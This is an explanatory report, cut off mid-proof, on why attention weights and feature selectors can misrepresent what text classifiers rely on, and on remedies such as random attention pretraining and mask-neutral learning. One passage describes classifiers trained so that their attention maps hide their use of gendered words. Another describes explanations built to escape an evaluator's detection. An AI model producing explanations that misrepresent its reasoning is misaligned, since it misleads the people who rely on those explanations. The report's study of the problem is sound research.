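# Debiasing attention weights so that they track label-relevant tokens

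## Attention weights as explanations, and two ways they can mislead

Many neural networks that process text use attention, which gives each input word a number, the attention weight, and multiplies the network's internal representation of that word by it. Words with weights near zero contribute little to the rest of the computation. The weights are easy to extract and draw as a heatmap over the text, so people often treat them as an explanation of the network's output. For example, they might say that a classifier called a review positive because of the words with high weights.

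Attention weights can mislead when read as explanations. Training adjusts the attention together with the layers that use its output, and nothing in ordinary training requires high weights to fall on words that carry evidence about the answer. Debiasing attention means changing the training procedure so that they do. Much of the founding work dates from 2020 and 2021 and concerns networks far smaller than today's language models. It followed a dispute that began in 2019 over whether attention weights explain anything.

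### A classifier with attention, step by step

For example, a classifier might have to label the one-line film review "The new Lindqvist film is superb." as positive or negative (Lindqvist is an invented director). The classifier works on tokens, the units into which software splits text. This review has seven tokens, one for each of its six words and one for the full stop.

1. The network looks up an embedding, a list of numbers, for each token. At this stage "superb" has the same embedding in every review.
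2. An encoder turns each embedding into a new vector that also reflects the surrounding tokens. In the 2019 studies the encoder was usually a BiLSTM, a network that runs over the text in both directions and carries information along as it goes.
3. The attention layer computes a score for each encoded vector and converts the scores into weights. In the version that Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used, the score of token i is uᵢ·c, where uᵢ = tanh(W hᵢ + b), hᵢ is the encoded vector, and training sets W, b and c. A softmax then gives the weight mᵢ = exp(uᵢ·c) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ·c), which makes every weight positive and the total 1.
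4. The network multiplies each encoded vector by its weight and adds up the results, m₁h₁ + … + m₇h₇. The whole review is now one vector.
5. An output layer turns that vector into a probability for each label.

Suppose the seven weights are 0.04, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.03, 0.65 and 0.03. A heatmap would highlight "superb" and leave the other tokens pale, so a reader would naturally conclude that the classifier responded to that word.

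In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021) use X for the representations that the weights multiply, M for the mask (the whole set of weights for one input), Y for the label, and X⊙M for the masked input, which is each representation times its own weight. The downstream layers, here the sum and the output layer, receive X⊙M and estimate E(Y | X⊙M), the expected label given the masked input.

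The weight 0.65 belongs to the sixth *encoded vector*, although the heatmap shows it on the sixth token. After a BiLSTM, that vector may hold information from any token in the review, including "Lindqvist".

### Soft attention and hard selectors

The weights above are soft, meaning they are fractions that let part of every token through, whereas a hard mask contains only zeros and ones. The best-known hard selector in this literature is L2X, which *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced to explain a separate, already trained model.

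In L2X, the user picks a number of features, k, such as ten words per review. A selector network scores every word in the review. During training, L2X makes k random draws according to those scores and merges them into a mask with entries close to 0 or 1. Strict zeros and ones would block the gradients that training relies on, so L2X uses a smooth approximation called the Gumbel-softmax trick. A second network, the predictor, receives only the masked review, and training adjusts both networks together to raise the probability that the predictor gives to the original model's output. This maximises a lower bound on how much the chosen words reveal about that output, measured as mutual information. After training, the k words with the highest scores are the explanation.

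L2X resembles ordinary attention in that both produce a mask and train it jointly with the layers that use it. Bai and colleagues therefore treat L2X as a hard form of attention and use it to test their remedies. But a result about one does not necessarily hold for the other.

An attention weight is meant to explain the network that contains it, while an L2X mask is meant to explain a separate network that never receives the masked input. That input goes to a predictor, which *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes as a surrogate trained to match the original network. In its word-level form, L2X removes an unselected word completely by zeroing its embedding before the predictor has combined it with anything. A low attention weight on an encoded vector removes much less, because the encoder may have copied the word's content into neighbouring vectors. A classifier with attention also learns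 from the labels in the data, whereas L2X learns from another model's outputs, including its mistakes. A training method that helps L2X choose better words therefore improves a tool for explaining other models, and it would take a separate experiment to show whether the method also makes the attention weights inside a BiLSTM or a transformer more trustworthy.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

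In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating two meanings of "trustworthy". An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Suppose the classifier labeled the example review positive because of the director's name, Lindqvist. A heatmap that highlights "superb" would then be plausible but unfaithful. One that highlights "Lindqvist" would be faithful, though most readers would find it odd.

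Jacovi and Goldberg give a higher-stakes example, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome there, worse than an obviously silly one. They also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. The alternative is to intervene, for example by deleting the highlighted tokens or keeping only those, and see what the model does.

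It is easy to make the two qualities diverge on purpose. The experiments in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) penalised classifiers during training for placing attention on certain tokens, such as gendered pronouns, but the classifiers went on using those tokens. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the debate, reports that the resulting attention maps led users to believe the models were unbiased.

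Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that no explanation short of the full model is perfectly faithful, so a counterexample will always turn up. They call for assessing how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task and set of inputs, which matters for judging any debiasing method.

### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different weights often produce the same prediction. In one negative film review, the trained BiLSTM classifier put its weight on "waste". They found a second set of weights that put it on "was" instead. With the rest of the network unchanged, the output stayed at 0.01, firmly negative, so the two words cannot both be the sole reason for the prediction. The weights also agreed poorly with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input word. On the IMDB film reviews,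 the average rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relation) was 0.37 with a BiLSTM encoder. It was about 0.65 with a simple encoder that does not mix the tokens, which suggests that mixing causes much of the disagreement.

Serrano and Smith tested a more modest claim, that the weights rank the encoded vectors correctly by importance, leaving aside which words those vectors came from. They zeroed out weights in trained classifiers until the predicted class changed. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance. Ranking by attention beat a random ranking, but ranking by gradients often changed the prediction with fewer removals.

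Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace's weights did not belong to any model that training could produce, because they were chosen separately for each review and detached from the layer that normally computes them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete adversarial models to match the original's predictions while distributing attention differently. This succeeded, but the adversarial weights worked poorly in a simple network that processes each token in isolation. On IMDB, that network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was 0.905 with the ordinary weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all tokens and 0.700 with the adversarial weights. Ordinary attention had therefore captured something about which tokens matter for the task. In their view, whether that counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible account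 or a faithful one.

Later reviews did not settle whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Bibal and colleagues found that the answer varies with the task and the architecture. In classifiers that take a single text, attention may act as little more than a gate. In translation, or in judging whether one sentence follows from another, altering the learned weights substantially hurts performance, and the weights look more like explanations. They also report that established explanation methods agree only slightly with one another. This weakens the argument from gradients, because a mismatch between attention and gradients is evidence against attention only if the gradients are right. Jain and Wallace had themselves declined to call gradients the ground truth. How to measure faithfulness was still an open question, according to Bibal and colleagues.

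The debate was also limited in scope. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that it mostly concerned BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism, while a transformer, the design behind current language models, contains many. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), still reports that several studies found standard attention incapable of giving true explanations, a stronger conclusion than the 2019 papers together support. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the matter contested and tests it in generative language models of up to about 3 billion parameters by shifting 16–24% of the attention and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted.

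Later evidence supports the call to judge faithfulness by degree. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), a study of detectors for fake speech, tested one attention mechanism in two standard settings. Attention correlated with measured causal contribution at +0.62 (p = 0.03) in one setting and −0.28 (p = 0.35) in the other. The second result gives no grounds for calling the attention faithful, even though the attention maps were equally stable in both settings.

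### Two faults under one name

When attention lands on the wrong token, people tend to blame a "spurious correlation". The phrase can mean two quite different things here.

Bai and colleagues describe the first, which they call a combinatorial shortcut. A classifier might put its weight on the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one, whatever those words are. In the example review, the weight falls on "The". That word gives no information about the film, but the downstream layers can still recover the label from which end of the review got the weight. The mask can encode the label in this way because attention and the downstream layers are trained jointly.

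*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that hard selectors can do the same with images of handwritten digits. When L2X selected a single pixel per image, its predictor still identified the digit with 96% accuracy. A selector with access to the whole image can encode the digit in the location of the pixel it chooses, even though the pixel's brightness alone cannot identify the digit.

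The second fault is a dataset correlation, which doesn't require a mask. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, defines an attribute a and a label y as correlated in the training data when P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y). Suppose half of all training reviews are positive, but 90% of those that mention Lindqvist are. Then the name predicts the label (0.9 against 0.5), and a classifier may come to rely on it. *UNMASK* distinguishes correlations in the data from the subset that a trained model exploits. The word "superb" satisfies the same inequality, so the statistics alone don't show that the name is bad evidence and the adjective is good. Recognizing this takes a person who knows that Lindqvist's next film could be terrible. If "label-relevant" means only that a token's presence helps to predict the label, both tokens qualify.

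If the classifier really does use the name "Lindqvist", a high weight on it accurately shows what the model relies on, even though the model is questionable. The weight misleads only readers who take the name as a sound reason to call the film good. With a combinatorial shortcut, however, the heatmap misrepresents the model, because the meaning of the highlighted word did not affect the prediction.

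Bai and colleagues offer the shortcut as one root cause of uninterpretable attention, but it is unlikely to explain all of the 2019 results. When Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights at random, the prediction often barely changed. If downstream layers had depended on the pattern of the mask, shuffling would have changed the prediction, so in those cases the more likely cause is an encoder that had already spread the evidence across the tokens. A good score on Wiegreffe and Pinter's test cannot rule out a shortcut, because weights that fall on "The" in positive reviews and on the full stop in negative ones would also guide a simple network well.

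Removing the shortcut does not remove the dataset correlation. Suppose the downstream layers learn perfectly from masks that have nothing to do with the label. Shown only the word "Lindqvist", they will estimate a 90% chance of a positive review, because that is the true figure in the data. Training attention to help those layers predict the label therefore favors putting weight on the name. Bai and colleagues warn that their datasets may be biased and that the resulting explanations may not match ordinary people's understanding. Conversely, even if the data were balanced so that half of Lindqvist's reviews were positive and half negative, a jointly trained classifier could still use the shortcut, putting its weight on "The" for one label and on the full stop for the other.

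## Theory: how joint training lets attention weights carry the label

The argument for the combinatorial shortcut depends on which masked inputs the downstream layers receive during training. Bai and colleagues define the best possible mask for an example, then ask why ordinary training would fail to find it.

### The ideal mask and the biased estimate

Take a review x with label y, and suppose that the true value of E(Y | x⊙m) were available for every mask m. With a hard mask, this is the share of positive reviews among all those with the same visible tokens. One mask is better than another if its estimate has a lower loss against y, and the ideal mask has the lowest loss of all:

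m* = argmin_m L(E(Y | x⊙m), y)

The masks need a limit, such as ten words per review or weights that add up to 1. Without one, the best mask would usually be one that shows everything.

We return to the positive review of the Lindqvist film, now with only one visible token. We assume that half of all reviews are positive, that "The" opens positive and negative reviews equally often, and that 95% of reviews containing "superb" are positive. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Showing "superb" gives a loss of −ln 0.95, about 0.05, while showing "The" gives −ln 0.5, about 0.69, so the ideal mask shows "superb".

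Now suppose that joint training has reached the pattern in Bai and colleagues' example, with the weight on the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The downstream layers have received "The" on its own only when the review was positive, so given that word, they estimate the probability of a positive review as close to 1. Showing "The" now gives a loss near zero, lower than the loss from showing "superb". The same minimisation therefore picks "The", which is useless to a human reader. The downstream layers fitted their training examples well, but those examples were a skewed sample of the possible pairs of text and mask.

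Bai and colleagues compare joint training to a clinical trial without randomisation, in which each mask is a treatment. If masks were assigned to texts at random, the average label for each masked input would be an unbiased estimate of E(Y | X⊙M). But attention computes the mask from the text, so the texts that get a given mask differ from the rest before it is applied. Bai and colleagues give the example of uranium miners, who tend to be stronger than other people before they start mining, so comparing life spans could make mining look harmless.

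Randomising the masks removes the bias from a prediction, the chance of a positive label given the visible tokens. It doesn't show that any of those tokens caused the label, so the causal vocabulary shouldn't be read too strongly. A mask can't change whether a review was positive, because the reviewer had already decided that.

The argument explains why a shortcut persists once it exists, but how training produces one is less clear. It may happen roughly as follows. Suppose that early in training, by chance, the first word gets the weight in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones. The downstream layers learn to estimate a 0.6 probability of a positive label when the first word gets the weight, which gives a loss of 0.51 on a positive review. Attending to "superb" gives a lower loss, but attending to any word in a lukewarm review gives a higher one if all its words are close to fifty-fifty.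 So attention moves to the first word in lukewarm positive reviews and away from it in lukewarm negative ones, and the estimate climbs. Once it passes 0.95, attending to the first word gives a lower loss than attending to "superb" too. If this sketch is right, the shortcut should take longer to develop in tasks with strong single-word clues.

### How much information a mask can hold

Jethani and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion by counting masks. They consider a hard selector trained jointly with a predictor. The training objective rewards accurate predictions and includes a penalty that grows with the number of visible features. A special marker replaces each hidden feature, so the predictor's input always shows the exact mask.

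Their Lemma 1 assumes that the input fully determines the label and that there are no more classes than features. Under those conditions, at the optimum, the selector shows the predictor at most one feature per input. The selector receives the whole input, so it can compute the class and encode it in the choice of mask. With D features, there are D + 1 such masks (one per feature, plus the empty mask), so each class can have its own. The predictor only has to learn which mask stands for which class. Any selector that shows more features incurs a higher penalty without improving prediction.

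The seven-token review has eight code words for only two classes. The code that shows the fewest tokens on average would show none for the more common class and any one token for the other.

Real reviews don't always fully determine their labels, so a further lemma lets each mask stand for a probability. A selector that shows at most two of seven tokens has 29 possible masks, and it could use these to transmit the probability of a positive review in steps of less than four percentage points. For a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, there are more than 300,000 masks that show two pixels.

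The one-pixel digit classifier from the previous section fits this account. When Jethani and colleagues gave the same selections to a model trained on random subsets of pixels, accuracy fell from 96% to 11.4%, roughly chance level for ten digits.

The lemma describes an optimum, though, which training may not reach. It also relies on a penalty for selecting more features. L2X has no such penalty and instead fixes the number of features, but Jethani and colleagues argue that the problem remains when that number is as small as accuracy allows. Softmax attention has neither a penalty nor a fixed number of features. Its fractional weights can encode more information than a hard mask can, but training does less to favor encoding the label in them.

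### Leaving out the feature that decides

A mask can mislead even when every feature it highlights is relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death in patients with chest pain. When troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, images of the heart are the best guide to the patient's prospects. When it is normal, the pain may have another source, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. A jointly trained selector can show the heart images when troponin is abnormal and the X-ray when it is normal, but never show troponin itself. The predictor doesn't need it because it can infer the troponin result from the type of image it receives.

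Lemma 2 generalises this to any label that depends on the input through a decision tree, with a different set of features at the end of each branch. Showing only the features at the end allows predictions as good as showing the whole path, with fewer features. The optimum therefore omits any feature that serves only to choose the branch. In Jethani and colleagues' synthetic data, jointly trained selectors still included the branching feature between 24% and 62% of the time, although the optimum never includes it. They attribute this to incomplete optimisation and, for L2X, to being allowed to select more features than it needed.

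Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, found the same kind of omission in explanations written by the language model Llama 3. Each review in their test used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film, then ended with either an instruction to swap the two adjectives or a sentence that left them as they were. They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and for all the words it based its answer on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the closing sentence that determined which one applied. Nobody had trained Llama 3 jointly with a predictor to produce these lists, so joint training can't be the only source of such omissions.

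### Two definitions from 2024

These arguments share an informal idea, that a selection can reveal more than the selected features do. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, made it exact. Write x_s for the values of the visible features. A selector has no label leakage if, for every possible selection,

P(y | x_s) = P(y | x_s, the selector chose s).

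If learning which selector made the choice changes the probability of the label, the selector leaks. In their example, the label is the sum of two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | Visible to the predictor | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x₁ = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x₂ = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x₂ = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The predictor can get every label right from three of the eight values. The labels 1 and 2 are equally likely given only that x₁ = 1, but someone who also knows the selector's rule can be certain that the label is 2.

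Oosterhuis and colleagues define feature leakage the same way, with the hidden features in place of the label. They prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values it shows.

Puli and colleagues call a selection "encoding" if, given the visible values, the label still depends on whether the selector chose those positions. Cases with zero probability don't count. They show that this definition is equivalent to two conditions. The visible values must not determine whether the selector would choose those positions, and learning that it did must change the probability of the label.

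One of their examples has three coin flips, a, b and c. The label copies a with probability 0.9 when c = 1, and copies b with probability 0.9 when c = 0. A selector shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. If we know only that a = 1, the label has a 70% chance of being 1. If we also know that the selector chose to show a, the chance rises to 90%, because this choice reveals that c = 1. Omitting c, the feature that determines which flip the label copies, is therefore a form of encoding, as is the code that uses first and last words.

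The two definitions agree about the label but differ about hidden features unrelated to it. If a selector showed a or b depending on a fourth, irrelevant coin, Oosterhuis and colleagues would call that feature leakage, but Puli and colleagues would not call it encoding. The terms can also be confusing because Puli and colleagues reserve "label leakage" for an older sense, in which the method that produces the explanation has access to the true label.

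By either definition, Bai and colleagues' ideal mask can leak, and they say it may depend on the label. In a negative review that praises the "superb" photography of a "dreadful" film, the ideal one-token mask shows "dreadful", but if the same text had carried a positive label, the mask would have shown "superb". So the share of positive reviews is higher among those where the mask shows "superb" than among all those that contain the word. This happens even though the estimate of E(Y | X⊙M) is unbiased by assumption. An unbiased estimate prevents an arbitrary code in which "The" stands for positive, but the mask can still select whichever word in the text agrees with the label.

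*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how well a selection of words can convey a label. It built explanations of film reviews from the statistical ties between words and labels, using only the predicted labels from the model being explained. An evaluator trained on random subsets of words still reached up to 83.7% accuracy from ten words.

Trained selectors also do this. Jethani and colleagues' REAL-X trains its predictor only on random masks. Oosterhuis and colleagues tested it on a small artificial problem with ten binary features, where they could closely approximate the best accuracy achievable without leakage. REAL-X exceeded that limit, as did the selection methods L2X, INVASE and TabNet. Puli and colleagues gave REAL-X images in which the colour of one part determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When it could select only one patch, REAL-X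 chose the deciding animal and left out the colour for every image in the dataset.

But zero leakage is a strict standard. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that if every combination of feature values can occur and the selector may show only one feature, a selector with zero leakage must choose that feature without regard to the input. A selector that picks the most telling word in a review would fail, although most people would want an explanation to do exactly that. A leak is therefore better evidence that the selection could carry information than that the explanation is worthless.

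Both definitions also concern hard masks, whereas softmax gives every token some weight. To apply the definitions to attention, one must decide which tokens count as visible, for instance only the one with the highest weight.

### Pooling, position and context

The counting arguments assume that the predictor can recover the exact mask from the masked input. The classifier described at the start of the report doesn't meet that assumption, because it adds up the weighted vectors before the output layer receives them. Suppose for now that each vector is a plain word embedding, and that the output layer computes its score by multiplying the sum by a vector w. Then

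w·(m₁h₁ + … + m₇h₇) = m₁(w·h₁) + … + m₇(w·h₇).

The result is a weighted average of one score per token. A word contributes the same amount per unit of weight wherever it appears, so the average doesn't preserve a code based purely on position.

But Bai and colleagues point out that different positions hold different words. Reviews often end with a full stop and rarely begin with one. Training can give "The" a positive score and the full stop a negative one. Attention then only has to shift weight between the two, and the word it favours encodes the label. In their experiment with meaningless default tokens, described later with the controlled experiments, the shortcut also appeared under sum pooling.

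Downstream layers can also recover position directly. Many networks add a positional encoding, a vector that depends on a token's place in the text, to each embedding. A "the" at the start then has a different vector from a "the" in the middle, and the output layer can score them differently. A BiLSTM has a similar effect, since its vectors for the first and last words reflect different stretches of text. If the downstream layers process the weighted vectors in order instead of summing them, they can detect the position of the weight without a positional encoding or a BiLSTM.

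Sum pooling doesn't stop an attention map from omitting the token that decides which input matters. Puli and colleagues argue that attention maps can encode in this way. The worked example in their appendix fails because the hidden switch can be inferred from the visible value, but an example built from their three coin flips does work. Suppose the attention layer computes its weights from c, putting nearly all the weight on a when c = 1 and on b when c = 0. The pooled value is then the coin that matters, so the classifier can reach 90% accuracy, the most the data allow. The heatmap highlights a or b but never c, even though every prediction also depends on c.

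Contextual encoders can also make a heatmap misleading, even when the mask carries no information about the label. Bai and colleagues treat each representation as standing for its own token, but after a BiLSTM or a transformer, the vector at "The" may also reflect "superb". A classifier could then put all its attention weight on the first vector of every review, whatever the label, and still predict well.

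Such a mask is constant, so it can't encode anything. Puli and colleagues use a constant selection as their simple example of an explanation that doesn't encode. But a heatmap that always highlights "The" doesn't show what the classifier used. Oosterhuis and colleagues argue that a selector without leakage guarantees faithful explanations. Their argument is reasonable when the predictor receives only the raw values of the visible features, but it fails when an encoder mixes the tokens before masking.

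Unbiased estimation wouldn't help here either, because the vector at "The" would still correctly predict the label even if the downstream layers learned from random masks. Shuffling the weights, as Jain and Wallace did, helps distinguish the two routes because it disrupts a code in the mask but not evidence that the encoder has already spread to other tokens. Bai and colleagues' default-token experiment largely avoids this complication by applying attention to fixed word embeddings and placing any further encoder after it. The experiment is therefore a clean test of whether the shortcut exists, but it doesn't measure how much the shortcut matters when attention comes after a BiLSTM.

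## Theory: training the later layers on masks that do not depend on the label

A combinatorial shortcut forms because the downstream layers learn from masks that already depend on the label. Bai and colleagues propose two remedies. Random attention pretraining trains the downstream layers on random masks. Mask-neutral learning keeps the masks that attention produces but reweights the training examples so that the masks no longer predict the label.

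### Random attention pretraining

The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a random mask for each training text, without regard to its words or its label. If masks show ten words, every set of ten positions is equally likely.
2. Train the downstream layers to predict the label from the masked texts.
3. Freeze the downstream layers, so that their parameters can no longer change.
4. Put a trainable attention layer in place of the random masks, and train that layer alone to reduce the loss.

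Consider the positive review of the Lindqvist film again, with one visible token. In step 2, the downstream layers learn the true probabilities of a positive label, 0.5 for "The" and 0.95 for "superb". In step 4, an attention layer that highlights "The" in every positive review has a loss of 0.69 each time. Under joint training, highlighting "The" so consistently would reduce the loss, because the downstream layers would raise their estimate for "The". With those layers frozen, the attention layer can reduce the loss only by highlighting tokens that they already associate with the right label.

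REAL-X, the method of Jethani and colleagues, provides the same protection without freezing anything. It trains its predictor on random masks that show each feature with probability 0.5. The selector gives each feature its own probability of being visible and learns to raise the log-probability that the predictor assigns to the correct label, minus a penalty λ for each visible feature. Every training step updates both networks, but the predictor's update uses only the random masks, so the selector's choices never influence it.

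Jethani and colleagues also tried training the predictor to completion before starting the selector. They scored the selections by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On three synthetic datasets, simultaneous training reached 0.774, 0.804 and 0.873, and training the predictor first reached 0.778, 0.801 and 0.872. The order makes little difference as long as the predictor is never trained on the selector's masks.

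They also prove that the training objective is highest when the predictor outputs the true probability P(y | x_s) for every subset s of the D features. Because the masks are independent of the data, the objective is an average with one term for each of the 2^D subsets. Each term is the expected log-probability of the label given the features in that subset, which the true probability maximises. A predictor flexible enough to act as a separate function for each subset could maximise every term at once.

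The argument does not depend on the figure 0.5. Any distribution that gives every subset some chance of appearing has the same optimum. If attention always shows ten words, random masks that show ten words are enough. In practice, the choice of distribution matters because real networks have limited flexibility and are trained on only a tiny share of the subsets.

### The cost of covering every mask

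There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose which ten words of a 200-word text to show. If a review is used in training a hundred times with a new mask each time, the later layers are trained on a hundred of these choices and have to generalize to the rest from other texts and other masks.

How hard that is depends on how the words combine. If each word contributes its own evidence, the downstream layers only need a good score for every word, so the task is easier than the huge number of masks suggests. Even so, a random ten-word mask shows a given keyword only 5% of the time, so a word that occurs in 100 training reviews is visible in about five of them per pass. Pairs of words are visible much less often. The downstream layers can learn what "not" and "good" mean together only when both are visible, and a ten-word mask shows a given pair 0.23% of the time. If 100 reviews contain the pair,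 it is visible about once every four or five passes. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining is inefficient because it has to explore all masks evenly, even if most of them are worthless.

Bernoulli(0.5) masks show a given keyword half the time and a given pair a quarter of the time. But they show about 100 of the 200 words at once, and the chance of showing exactly ten is around 10⁻⁴⁴. A selector that keeps only ten words therefore depends on estimates for a kind of mask that its predictor was never trained on. The predictor's estimate may still be poor when "superb" is one of ten visible words, even if it was trained on many masks that show "superb" among a hundred.

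*Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) uses a compromise for tables and images. For each training example, it draws a masking rate uniformly between 0 and 1, then hides each feature with that probability. It also hides everything in 5% of cases and nothing in 15%. On a 200-word text, this method would show exactly ten words in about 0.4% of examples, because a uniform rate makes every number of visible words equally likely. A given keyword would still be visible more than half the time. Training takes longer, however, and the paper doubled the maximum number of passes used for models that receive the full input.

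Soft masks raise a similar problem, since their weights can take any values that add up to 1. If pretraining drew the seven weights for the Lindqvist review uniformly from all such sets, some token would get a weight above 0.65 only 1.3% of the time. In a 200-token text, this would essentially never happen. A trained attention layer may well concentrate its weight that strongly, and the frozen layers would then receive inputs outside the range they were trained on.

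### Is interpretability guaranteed?

Bai and colleagues argue that "the interpretability is guaranteed" because the downstream layers learn without bias and then stay fixed. They later concede that these layers may estimate E(Y | X⊙M) poorly when the input has many features or when features interact strongly. This limitation weakens the guarantee more than it might seem to, because of how attention uses the estimates.

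Randomising the masks removes a systematic error, since the texts that get a given mask no longer differ from the rest. It doesn't remove random error, which is large where data are thin. Attention then searches for the mask with the lowest loss, and this search favours estimates whose errors happen to lower the loss. For example, a long positive review might contain 40 neutral words, each of which appeared alone only three times during pretraining. By chance, about five of them will have appeared alone only in positive reviews. Downstream layers that fitted those cases exactly would give these five words an estimate near 1, ahead of 0.95 for "superb". Attention would then highlight one of the five, even though it has no bearing on the label and the layers weren't trained jointly. Regularisation and shared embeddings reduce such errors, but unbiasedness alone doesn't rule them out.

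Such estimates can be exploited on purpose. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* queried an evaluator trained on random masks to find single tokens that made it predict a chosen label. Explanations assembled from these tokens by majority vote scored well enough to escape detection once they contained at least 50 tokens.

Estimation error occurs even in small problems. With 11 features there are only 2,048 subsets, so Jethani and colleagues could train a separate model for each one and compare these models with EVAL-X, a single evaluator that learns from coin-flip masks just as REAL-X's predictor does. EVAL-X underestimated the AUROC of the selections by 0.011 to 0.027 on one dataset and by at most 0.005 on the other two. Those errors are small, but nobody can run the same check on a 200-word text. One drawback of REAL-X, according to *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps,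 2026), is that its predictor must handle arbitrary subsets, whose number grows exponentially with the number of features.

Puli and colleagues prove that when the estimates are exact and a selector may show any number of features, the best selection never encodes. The visible values in such a selection predict the label as well as the whole input does, so the choice of features can't add any information about the label. The result fails when the number of features is limited. The average losses are easy to work out for their example with three coin flips, a, b and c, in which c determines whether the label copies a or b.

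| Visible coins | Exact, fixed estimates | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| c only | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| a only | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| a when c = 1, b when c = 0 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| c and the coin it points to | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Under joint training, leaving out c does not worsen the objective, because the predictor can infer c from the choice between a and b. With fixed estimates, leaving it out worsens the objective by about 0.12. A selector that may show two coins therefore does better by including c, but one that may show only one coin still does best by hiding it, which is why REAL-X left out the deciding colour when it could select only one patch of an image. A penalty has the same effect as this limit when λ is above 0.12, because the penalty for showing c then exceeds the benefit. Limits of ten words or 25 pixels are common in this field, so this gap in the guarantee matters even where estimation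 is easy.

The guarantee also requires that masking a token's vector hides that token from the downstream layers. If a BiLSTM or a transformer mixes the tokens before the mask is applied, other vectors can still carry information about the masked token, and random masks may even make this worse. An encoder that trains alongside the downstream layers in step 2 can reduce the loss by copying "superb" into all seven vectors, because every random mask then reveals it. With ordinary attention, such copying reduces the loss less, because attention can learn to select the right vector.

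Masking the tokens before any mixing avoids this. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does so through "masked fine-tuning", which trains a language model to work with any set of tokens missing. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes a copy of a model on inputs with random parts removed. When scoring explanations, it removes no more than the fraction removed in training, which avoids the mismatch between coin-flip masks and ten-word selections. Both methods use random masks to test explanations and do not change how attention is trained.

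### Joint training with a disguised mask

Ellinson and colleagues keep joint training and try to make the mask unreadable. In their method, Hide&Seek, the predictor receives

z = m⊙x + (1 − m)⊙x̂,

where x̂ contains random values drawn separately for each feature from the data. A feature with mask value 0 becomes a random but ordinary-looking value instead of a blank. The predictor can no longer read a code from the pattern of blanks, because there aren't any. Ellinson and colleagues note that a predictor could still learn to spot unlikely combinations of values, although they found no leakage in their experiments.

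The selector can also reveal the label through a feature unrelated to it, such as a coin flip. In positive examples, the selector keeps the flip if it is heads and replaces it with a new flip if it is tails. In negative examples, it does the reverse. The predictor then receives heads in 75% of positive examples and 25% of negative ones, and joint training lets it learn this connection. REAL-X's predictor can't learn it because it never trains on the selector's masks.

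### Mask-neutral learning

Random pretraining spends most of its effort on masks that a sensible attention layer would never produce. Mask-neutral learning trains on attention's own masks and multiplies the loss on each example by a weight,

w = P(y) / P(y | m),

where P(y) is the overall share of label y, and P(y | m) is its share among examples with mask m. An example counts for less if its label is common for its mask, and for more if its label is rare.

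Some of the same researchers had already used this kind of weighting on biased datasets. *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) applied it to pairs of questions, because how often a question occurred in the dataset helped to predict whether a pair were duplicates. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) applied it to online comments, because 57.4% of those containing the word "gay" were labelled "toxic", against 9.6% of all comments. The proof for masks follows the 2020 proof almost line by line, with the mask in place of the identity term.

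Bai and colleagues base their proof on a hypothetical mask-neutral distribution Q. Each example from Q has an indicator S, and the downstream layers are trained only on examples with S = 1, whose distribution is P. The proof relies on four assumptions.

1. P(·) = Q(· | S = 1). The downstream layers receive exactly the selected examples.
2. Q(Y | M) = Q(Y). In Q, the mask doesn't predict the label.
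3. Q(S = 1 | X, Y, M) = Q(S = 1 | Y, M) > 0. Given the label and the mask, selection doesn't depend on the text, and every combination of label and mask has some chance of selection.
4. P(M) = Q(M) and P(Y) = Q(Y). Selection doesn't change how common each mask or each label is overall.

Assumptions 1 and 4 allow the weight to be written in terms of Q:

w = Q(y) / Q(y | m, S = 1).

By Bayes' theorem, the denominator equals Q(S = 1 | y, m) Q(y | m) / Q(S = 1 | m). Assumption 2 turns Q(y | m) into Q(y), which cancels with the numerator. Assumption 4 turns Q(S = 1 | m) into Q(S = 1). This leaves

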